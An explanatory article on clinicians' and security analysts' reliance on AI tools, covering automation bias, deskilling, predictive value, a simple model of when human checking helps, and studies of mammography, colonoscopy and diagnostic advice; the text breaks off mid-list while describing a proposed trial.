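# Dependence on AI in health care and security: automation bias, loss of skill and system failure

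## What AI systems do in hospitals and security teams

Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care and security means that clinicians or security staff rely on software to notice, interpret or decide things they remain responsible for. In hospitals, the software reads scans and live video, predicts which patients will deteriorate, suggests diagnoses and drafts notes. In security teams, it searches records of computer activity for signs of intrusion, ranks the warnings and sometimes blocks an attack by itself. Staff in both fields look for something rare and dangerous in more material than they can examine closely. They are also expected to correct the software when it errs and to carry on without it when it stops. Researchers do not yet know whether people can still do so after years of assistance, and they have studied the question far more in medicine than in security.

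An *assisting system* is software that advises a person or acts for them on a task the person remains responsible for. Some follow fixed rules, for example by sounding an alarm when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Others learned their task from examples. These include *large language models* (LLMs), AI models that produce text, which clinicians and security analysts now use for diagnosis, summaries and investigations. *Clinical decision support* is the broad medical term for software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about individual patients.

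### A colonoscopy with computer-aided detection

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, precancerous growths that can usually be removed during the procedure. The doctor pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel and searches mostly while slowly pulling it back.

*Computer-aided detection* (CADe) is software that marks suspicious areas in a medical image or live video. During a colonoscopy, it analyses the video on the doctor's screen frame by frame and draws a box around any patch that resembles the growths in its training images. The doctor decides whether the box surrounds a growth or only a bubble, a fold or a scrap of stool, and whether and how to remove any growth. The thoroughness of the search also still depends on the doctor, who steers the camera, because CADe cannot mark a growth hidden behind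 a fold if the doctor never points the camera there.

Hospitals judge that thoroughness by the *adenoma detection rate* (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals can calculate it with CADe switched on or off, so researchers use it to test whether doctors accustomed to the software find adenomas less often without it.

### A security alert

A *security operations centre* (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks. Hubbard (2026), writing for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, divides the work into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats.

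Suppose an employee's account logs in at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff, and ten minutes later starts to download files in bulk. A detection rule matches the pattern and raises an alert. The AI system receives the alert, along with the login records, the account's usual behaviour and lists of internet addresses that attackers have used before. It returns a severity score, a paragraph of explanation and a suggested verdict. The analyst then decides whether to close the alert, investigate it or escalate it to someone more senior, a step called *alert triage*. To do this, the analyst has to check the explanation against facts the software may not have, for instance that the employee is travelling and has a deadline. If the attack looks real, the analyst must also decide whether locking the account is worth the work it would interrupt.

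Unlike the doctor, who watches the whole video whether or not a box appears, a security analyst could never read all the records behind the alerts, and often cannot read all the alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of theirs uninvestigated. The SANS Institute, which published the paper with sponsorship from the company TandemTrace, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes.

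Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI to SOCs, gives a lower count, a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. The mean is close to 1,000 because the biggest organisations get far more. Even 100 is too many for a small team to examine properly. The same survey puts the median thorough investigation at about 45 minutes, so 100 alerts would take 75 hours of work every day.

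### Systems that advise, filter or act

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software advises the doctor by drawing a box around a suspicious area of the image. The doctor sees the same image and can examine that area and overrule the software. A person can catch bad advice if they examine the evidence themselves and know enough to interpret it.

Other software filters what a person sees. A radiology program may move scans with a suspected brain bleed to the top of the reading list, an LLM may condense a patient's record to one page, and a SOC platform may close low-scoring alerts before any analyst opens them. The person can check what the software shows but has no particular reason to look for what it leaves out. Reordering scans hides less than closing alerts, because a radiologist still reads the scans at the bottom of the list later, while nobody reads a closed alert unless someone goes back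 for it.

User reports and analysts' unprompted searches may reveal some of the problems that a filter hides, though perhaps only after the attacker has done some damage. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said that alerts from security software on computers and other devices prompt a SOC to respond, 77% named reports from users, and 63% named evidence from analysts' unprompted searches for threats.

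A third kind of software acts unless someone stops it. A security product may cut a laptop off from the network and notify the analyst afterwards, and some insulin pumps use glucose sensor readings to adjust the dose without the wearer approving each change. To prevent harm from an error, a person must notice the action, understand it and know how to reverse it before the harm occurs. Some actions do harm immediately, which leaves no time to intervene. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how automated responses can be manipulated into disrupting the organisation they protect, and argues for limits on what such software may do.

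A single product can do all of this. The platform that handles the 3 a.m. login might close most of the night's other alerts, recommend a verdict on that login and lock the account if the score is high enough. It is therefore useful to assess any product by what it does at a given step and what the person can still see at that step.

### Errors, reliance and skill

An *error of commission* is acting on incorrect automated advice, as when a doctor cuts into a harmless fold because the software drew a box around it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the doctor passes over an adenoma that has no box around it. Security analysts make the same two errors when they lock an innocent employee's account on the software's recommendation, or miss an intruder whose activity it scored as routine. Errors of omission are harder to discover because there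 is no action to question.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. *Complacency* is monitoring a system less closely than its actual error rate warrants, so a person who rarely checks a system that rarely errs is not necessarily complacent. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who ignores every box that software draws on a colonoscopy image will never cut into a harmless fold because the software marked it, but will also get no help from it in finding growths.

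Three more terms describe what may happen to people who use the software for months or years. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through reduced use. For example, an experienced doctor's eye for flat, pale adenomas might dull after years of waiting for the software to mark them. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work during training, as with a junior analyst who has only approved or rejected the software's verdicts and never reached one from raw records. *Mis-skilling* is learning a system's errors or biases as if they were correct practice. If the software regularly and wrongly scores one kind of login as harmless, a trainee who learns from its scores will come to think so too. The remedies differ. Practice may bring back a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs teaching, and someone who learned it wrongly must first find out that they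 did.

Staff need their own skills most when the software fails. In an *unnoticed failure*, the system runs normally but gives wrong output that nobody detects. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training data. An outage is obvious, and the hospital or SOC then needs a *fallback*, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that do the work when the assisting system is unavailable.

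### What a flag is worth

How often a person should believe the software depends on its accuracy and on how rare the problem is. The invented counts below describe 10,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

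*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the software flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are right. Although sensitivity and specificity are both high, this share is only 90 out of 585, or about 15%. There are more than five false flags for every true one because so many more people are healthy than sick that even a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false flags.

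If the disease is ten times rarer, with 10 cases in 10,000, the same software finds 9 of them and raises about 500 false flags, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. Security teams often face similar conditions because nearly all network activity is harmless. Colonoscopy does too, even though adenomas are common in older adults, because CADe analyzes thousands of video frames in each examination and most show no growth.

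The unflagged scans, by contrast, give a radiologist little reason to doubt the software, which is right about 99.9% of them. Only 10 of the 9,415 contain the disease, and these are all the cases the software missed. A radiologist who rechecked every unflagged scan would open about 940 for each missed case found. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to missed cases, because a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 99% of all the scans, flagged and unflagged.

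Security staff usually call sensitivity *recall* and positive predictive value *precision*. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 45% of respondents tracked the time and money that AI saved them and 37% tracked precision, but only 25% tracked recall. This may be partly because recall is hard to measure. A team can find false alarms among the alerts it already has, but it needs some other way to find missed attacks.

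### How widely doctors and security teams use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 72% had adopted at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024. Most of that use is for reading and writing text. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reported that 81% use AI in their practices, but the survey labels that figure "any awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers.

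| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

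Only the last row is clearly about clinical judgement, and about one physician in six reports that use. Some of the other uses in the table can also affect clinical judgement. Billing codes are paperwork, but a doctor who reads a chart summary instead of the chart will not learn of an allergy that the summary leaves out. Summaries of research also bear on treatment, and their use has tripled in two years.

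The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public list of authorised devices that use AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, counted 950 in August 2024 and over 1,250 in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gave about 1,450 in June 2026, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 in September 2026. These figures show how many products have been cleared for sale, not how many hospitals use them. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the list is incomplete because the agency identifies devices mainly by AI-related terms in public documents. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations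 and found that measuring and analysing images was the most common function, though its share had recently fallen.

As of September 2026, the list contained no device built on an LLM or other generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. It therefore leaves out much of the software that physicians use most. The Congressional Research Service explains that American law does not treat administrative software as a medical device, and that it also exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, the professional can "independently review the basis for the recommendations". This exemption relies on doctors' ability to check the recommendations, which dependence on AI might weaken.

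Published figures for AI use in security run from under 30% to nearly 80%, largely because the surveys asked different questions of different people. ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, surveyed 436 professionals and found that 30% of teams had integrated AI security tools (ISC2, 2025). Its larger workforce study of the same year put the figure at 28%, with another 19% of organisations testing such tools and 22% in early evaluation (summarised in ISC2, 2026). *Automate or Amplify*, a blog post by the vendor WatchGuard, misreads these results by adding the three figures together and reporting that 69% of organisations already use AI.

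Crowley's June 2026 survey of 444 security staff found that 79% use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have it in a defined SOC workflow. The 36% is close to ISC2's figure. The other 43% use the tools outside any defined workflow, so their managers may have little idea which decisions already depend on AI. Bromiley reports that active use rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, but all 536 of his respondents worked for organisations that were already adopting AI or planning to, so 78% is a poor estimate for the field as a whole. He also works for Prophet Security, and the SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for the survey, including Google and Microsoft.

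In his breakdown by task, security teams most often use generative AI to analyse logs (56%) and explain threats (51%), ahead of writing policies (42%) and incident reports (40%). Unlike physicians, who use AI much more for paperwork than for diagnosis, these teams use it most for interpretive work. When AI of all kinds is counted, 47% use it to investigate incidents and 39% for automated incident response, which may include both software that waits for an analyst's approval and software that acts without it. Only 7% of the teams using AI describe their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little human oversight.

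## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

People check software less as they get used to it being right. Suppose a doctor starts using computer-aided detection (CADe) in colonoscopy. For the first few weeks, the doctor searches the whole screen and compares each box the software draws with what they see. The software rarely misses a growth they would have caught, so the doctor comes to trust it, stops expecting misses, and gives more attention to the camera, the patient's comfort and the clock. One day the software fails to mark a flat adenoma, and the doctor doesn't notice it either. The patient goes home with a normal result and nobody learns of the mistake, so the doctor has no reason to start checking again.

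Even careful checking reveals little about rare errors. If the software errs in 1% of cases, a doctor who checks 100 of them and recognises every error still has a 37% chance of finding none. A doctor who recognises only half of the errors has a 61% chance of finding none. Someone who later checks only one case in ten will come across an error about once in every 1,000 cases.

Doctors also learn about false alarms sooner than about misses. A doctor can see within seconds that the software has drawn a box around a bubble, but may learn of a missed adenoma years later or never. Doctors' trust in the software may therefore depend more on how often it raises false alarms than on how often it misses something.

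### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process industries, where engineers had automated the routine control of plants. Operators still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she argued that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but somebody must notice when an alarm stops working, and operators do not closely watch a system that has long worked acceptably. Plants traditionally made operators log readings to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring doctors or analysts to click to approve every AI recommendation could fail for the same reason.

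Bainbridge also called checking the computer "an impossible task", even for an operator who pays attention. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot verify each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, that judgement is a poor standard for checking it.

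Her argument applies more to some assisting systems than to others. A doctor can look at the area a computer-aided detection (CADe) system has marked and often tell a growth from a bubble, but a security analyst can hardly recalculate a severity score that draws on thousands of login records.

Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. The controller compensates for the fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Large language models (LLMs) pose a similar problem because their incomplete chart summaries read as smoothly as complete ones.

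### Attention, workload and rare problems

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and explained both largely through attention. Complacency appears when monitoring an automated task competes with tasks that people must do themselves, because they shift their limited attention to those other tasks. Automation bias appears because a person who already has an answer from the system gives less attention to information that might contradict it. On this account, people can stop checking a system without believing that it is infallible, and both experts and beginners do so.

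A heavy workload makes complacency more likely, and checking adds to the workload. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Time pressure can also make people stop checking, even when they do not trust the system too much. An analyst who receives more alerts than they can investigate in a shift may doubt the software's verdicts and still accept most of them.

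Cancers appear in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays), according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without software. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that researchers have found this effect in expert mammographers too. Good detection software makes targets rarer still among the scans it leaves unflagged. Many misses among unflagged scans are therefore evidence of overreliance only if people would have missed fewer of the same cases without the software. Patterson and Kunar report that misses and false alarms both increase when detection software fails, which they attribute to overreliance.

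People may also check less because they expect someone else to check. A junior analyst may approve a verdict believing a senior colleague will review it, while the senior colleague assumes the junior one has read the raw records. This *diffusion of responsibility* can occur even if both distrust the software. Most research on these causes comes from laboratories, industrial control and medicine, so applying it to a security operations centre (SOC) is an inference.

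### Where people look when software helps them

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of people watching 29 short colonoscopy videos. Seventeen videos contained one polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. The other 12 contained no polyps, only false boxes drawn by the computer-aided detection (CADe) system. The 21 participants were doctors and nurses, 10 of them novices. Each watched every video once with CADe and once without, three weeks apart, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. The eye-tracking data were usable for 17 participants.

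| Median result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to spot a polyp | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Times a participant mistook healthy tissue for a polyp | 4 | 6 |
| Eye travel, all videos | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Eye travel, videos without a polyp | 369 cm | 330 cm |

The computer-aided detection (CADe) software marked polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, but it did not make participants significantly faster. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent the time they gained checking the boxes it drew. Both novices and experienced staff also made more errors of commission with CADe.

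Eye travel fell by about 6% overall and 11% in the videos without polyps. The researchers suspect that participants were waiting for a box to appear. Participants found no fewer polyps, but the reduced eye travel could matter when the software fails to mark one. The experiment also differs from a real colonoscopy, in which the doctor steers the camera while watching the screen.

Other research supports the idea that detection depends on where doctors look. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* found that doctors who look more at the edges of the screen and the bowel tend to have higher detection rates. A trial of 400 patients, which the American Gastroenterological Association describes in *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, tested this directly. Doctors who received eye-tracking feedback while withdrawing the camera had an adenoma detection rate of 53.3%,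 against 39.2% for usual colonoscopy. The trial did not test whether CADe makes doctors look at the edges less.

In mammography, a reader may search an image alone and then again with the software's marks. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people search less thoroughly the first time because they know help is coming. They asked 52 people without expertise to look for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in 100 artificial images with the software and 100 without. The team tracked the eyes of 48 participants, who covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks would follow.

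Although they searched less thoroughly, participants found more of the targets that the software marked and did not find significantly fewer of the unmarked ones. The experiment could have missed a small drop in the unmarked targets found, and it is only partial evidence on diffusion of responsibility because the same person did both searches.

An earlier experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tested 47 untrained observers. Those who had the software searched images less completely and were more likely to miss targets it had not marked, according to Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*.

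The way software presents its advice may explain part of the difference between studies. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) used software that displayed a mark only when the person clicked on a suspicious spot. Untrained observers covered 65% of the image and found 67.3% of the targets without the software, and covered 66% and found 65.7% with it. Neither difference was significant. In a second experiment, the software also scored each image from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to contain a target. Observers looked at images with scores above 5 for at least 10% longer than at the same images without a score, and at images with scores below 4 for at least 5% less time. They also made more false identifications on high-scoring images.

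### Who trusts the software

Clinicians who use the same kind of software do not all come to trust it. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who perform colonoscopies and had used computer-aided detection (CADe) software. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and took place after a trial of the software.

The doctors' trust in CADe depended partly on whether they thought it could find polyps that mattered and partly on whether it fitted into their work. Some who doubted its current performance kept using it because they expected later versions to be better. Barkun and colleagues suggest that some of this optimism may come from not wanting to seem resistant to progress.

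None of the doctors relied on CADe alone to search for growths. Early-career doctors tended to rely on it most and often responded to every box, even those around tiny growths that might not matter. Mid-career doctors usually did their own search and used CADe as a safety net, having learned to ignore false boxes. Most late-career doctors stopped using it because they found the boxes distracting and thought they gained little. Barkun and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted 26 to 27 false boxes per colonoscopy, most of them brief.

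These accounts support the idea that visible false alarms reduce trust. They also suggest that a doctor who already finds most polyps has less reason to leave the search to the software. But the 13 interviews covered only a handful of doctors at each career stage. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they did not measure what the doctors did during colonoscopies. The eye-tracking experiment offers limited support. Troya and colleagues found that novices looked at false boxes for about 50% of the time the boxes were on screen, compared with 43% for experienced staff. But experienced staff still mistook more healthy tissue for polyps with CADe than without it.

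Clinicians can also reject too much advice. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that software helped radiologists make fewer errors reading mammograms, even though they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. Radiologists should ignore prompts that mark healthy tissue, so this figure does not show how much good advice they rejected.

### When it makes sense to check less

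People have limited attention, so relying on a system that performs better than they do can be rational. A doctor who rechecks what the software almost always gets right has less attention for steering the camera into hidden folds, and a security analyst who does so has less time for unopened alerts. In colonoscopy, AI assistance has usually improved results. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Anyone who sensibly relies on imperfect software will sometimes miss what it misses, so a single missed adenoma does not prove that the doctor was biased.

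A mammography study supports this view. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately overall with AI, although it found no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. In the study, 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer (Radiological Society of North America, *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*). With AI, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it, according to the trade report *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*. Gommers and colleagues interpret the change in viewing pattern as a more efficient search.

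Troya and colleagues also found that people searched less widely when using software, but warned of overreliance. Eye movements alone cannot settle the disagreement, because efficient and complacent readers both look less at unmarked areas. It is also uncertain how far the mammography result applies to ordinary screening, where radiologists find cancer in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with half in the study.

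The argument for delegation also depends on knowing the system's error rate for the patients or alerts at hand. A system with a low average error rate can still perform poorly on one kind of case, and a new scanner can raise the error rate after staff have stopped checking closely enough to notice.

### A model of checking

A simple calculation shows when a person's check reduces errors. Suppose software gives advice on a yes/no decision, such as whether a scan shows a disease, and a person makes the final choice. The software is wrong with probability *e*. The person accepts wrong advice with probability *a* and rejects right advice with probability *r*.

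The final decision is wrong if the person accepts wrong advice, which happens with probability *ea*, or rejects right advice, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)*r*. The joint error rate is therefore:

*ea* + (1 − *e*)*r*

The table applies this formula to 10,000 decisions by a person who accepts half of all wrong advice (*a* = 0.5) and rejects 2% of right advice (*r* = 0.02).

| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 1% of cases |
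|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software alone | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong advice the person accepts | 250 | 50 |
| Right advice the person rejects | 190 | 198 |
| Errors by person and software together | 440 | 248 |
| Joint error rate | 4.4% | about 2.5% |

Checking reduces the error rate of the less accurate software from 5% to 4.4%, but raises that of the more accurate software from 1% to about 2.5%. With the more accurate software, the person corrects 50 mistakes but introduces 198 by rejecting correct advice, which is far more common than wrong advice. Even someone who caught all of this software's mistakes would still introduce those 198 and do worse than the software alone.

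Checking reduces total errors only if the mistakes it corrects outnumber those it introduces:

*r* / (1 − *a*) < *e* / (1 − *e*)

The left side is how often the person rejects right advice divided by how often they reject wrong advice. For the person in the table it is 0.04, so their checking helps only if the software is wrong in more than about 3.8% of cases.

In *Suspicious minds*, observers clicked to call up marks and accepted an average of 87.3% of the true ones and 68.0% of the false ones. At roughly those rates, checking would reduce errors only if more than about 28% of the marks were wrong, because otherwise observers would reject more true marks than false ones. Trained radiologists might do much better, and these observers had found each spot suspicious before they saw the mark.

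The model makes several assumptions:

- **There are only two answers.** The software advises on every case, with no flag counting as a "no". Rejecting wrong advice then always produces the right answer, whereas a doctor choosing among several diagnoses could replace one wrong answer with another.
- **The person is equally good at checking every case.** In practice, people and software may struggle with the same ones. Of the five polyps that the software took longest to mark in the study by Troya and colleagues, four were also among the five that unaided participants took longest to find. People may therefore accept wrong advice most often where the software is most likely to give it.
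- **The person's behaviour does not change with the software's accuracy.** If people check less as errors become rarer, *a* rises as *e* falls. They may also reject less right advice, which would lower *r*.
- **All errors are equally harmful, and checking takes no time.** A missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

The conclusion can change if some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and the software misses 10 of them and raises 90 false alarms, an error rate of 1%. The person in the table would find 5 of the missed cancers but wrongly dismiss about 2 that the software had flagged. Checking would therefore reduce missed cancers from 10 to about 7 but raise false alarms from 90 to about 241. A hospital might reasonably accept about 151 more false alarms to find about three more cancers, even though checking increases the total number of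 errors.

### How to tell delegation from bias

Researchers could distinguish sensible delegation from automation bias by changing the software's error rate and observing whether people change how much they check. Someone who delegates sensibly should check more, and so accept less wrong advice, when they learn that errors have become common or when they face a kind of case that the software handles badly. Someone with automation bias would keep accepting wrong advice at much the same rate, perhaps even after seeing evidence against it.

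Such an experiment needs people to judge the same cases without the software, to show which ones they would have got wrong anyway. It also needs plenty of correct advice, because a person who rejected everything would look vigilant if researchers counted only how much wrong advice each person caught. Trials that plant wrong advice can measure *a* directly, but they show whether checking is worthwhile only if they also measure *r* and use a realistic error rate.

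Several late-career doctors interviewed by Barkun and colleagues said that they tried computer-aided detection (CADe) again every few months to see whether it had improved. Retesting a system periodically is sensible, but a few colonoscopies would be too small a test. An increase of 8.1 percentage points in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) means finding an adenoma in about one more patient out of every 12, which a doctor could easily overlook without counting.

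## What happens when clinicians are given wrong AI advice

To study how often clinicians accept wrong advice, researchers usually give them real or invented cases with a recommendation attached to each, make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose, and count the correct answers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong advice often lowered performance in the 13 studies that distinguished it from right advice.

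Measuring the harm from wrong AI advice requires a comparison with clinicians who had no advice. Clinicians given wrong advice may score lower than those given right advice because the wrong advice misled them or because the right advice helped the others.

### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The readers believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no AI had produced them. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

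| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. With incorrect suggestions, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. That group had only five readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

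Under the model of checking from the previous section, these figures imply that the very experienced readers would be more accurate than the software alone only if it were wrong in more than about 28% of cases, and the inexperienced readers only if it were wrong in more than about half. In the experiment, the simulated AI was wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases. Over those 40, the very experienced readers were right about 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI and about 62% for the inexperienced readers.

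The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged without one. It also measured only the category, and a radiologist can choose the right category but the wrong care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with misleading estimates of cancer risk. Their BI-RADS accuracy did not fall significantly, but their decisions about what to do next became significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate.

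### Physicians trained to question AI

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an LLM in Pakistan in 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI*. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

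Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the partly flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of vignettes with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the partly flawed advice.

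These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If both arms did equally well on the other three, physicians given flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the vignettes with errors. This may be partly because they did not always look at the advice. About 70% of participants in each arm consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The control arm had correct AI advice, so the trial does not compare AI with no AI. If the physicians would have scored 80% without AI, flawed advice lowered one arm's score by about 7 points and correct advice raised the other's by about 5. If they would have scored 73%, flawed advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap between the arms came from correct advice.

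The trial also does not show whether the training worked. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The course did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but they might have done worse without it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 AI-trained physicians.

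### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Experiments that do include unaided clinicians show that wrong advice can make them perform worse than they would alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell significantly, from 62% without AI to below 55% with inaccurate AI advice. They treated more patients who did not need treatment and failed to treat more patients who did. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations also lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when the software displayed visual explanations.

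*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people interpreted X-rays before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Without the measurement before feedback, a comparison of right and wrong advice would have shown a gap of about 18 points, nearly three-quarters of which came from the benefit of right advice. The gaps in the experiments by Dratsch and Qazi are not estimates of harm for the same reason, although the ratio may well differ in mammography or with written vignettes. Participants in the X-ray study had also recorded an answer before they saw the feedback, which may have made them less willing to abandon it.

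*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence on errors of omission, where the software fails to flag a problem. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI product made by Lunit. Sánchez reports that, for cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

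False prompts did much less damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers maintained good specificity even though they spent less time looking at the falsely marked areas. False prompts may still slow reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for cases with none, although cases with many prompts may have been more complicated.

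The study was small, and the researchers had chosen cases in which the software made many errors. All ten readers worked without AI first, so fatigue or a change in their habits between the two rounds could account for some of the difference. However, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that found an effect in the same direction. Incorrect prompts from older detection software led readers to miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided.

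### Whether a colleague's mistake does the same harm

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague has a similar effect. If they are right, these experiments may show more about how physicians take advice than about AI. Neither Dratsch's experiment nor Qazi's can test the objection, because all the advice in both came from an AI system or appeared to.

A suitable trial would give identical text to different groups and change only its supposed source. It would need five arms:

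- no advice
- right advice labelled as coming from an AI
- the same right advice labelled as coming from a colleague
- wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI
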